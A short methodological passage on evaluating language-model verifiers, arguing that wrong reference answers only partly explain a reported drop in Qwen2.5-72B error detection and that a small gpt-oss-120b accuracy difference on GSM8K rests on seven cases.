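Wrong reference answers could have contributed to the drop in error detection that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B, from 68% with a weak generator to 17% with a strong one. They compared only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. A problem with a wrong reference would almost always be among these, because the grader marks even correct solutions wrong. On such a problem, the strong generator's "wrong" answer is probably right, and a good verifier should accept it. But this can't plausibly explain the whole drop. If the verifier rejected 68% of real errors and 5% of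 right answers, about 81% of the strong generator's apparent errors would have to be right answers for the measured rate to fall to 17%.

A small difference between two methods may depend on very few grades. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b was 0.6 percentage points more accurate when it judged freely than when it followed the form that Agrawal and colleagues prescribed. That difference is seven cases out of 1,170, few enough to check by hand.
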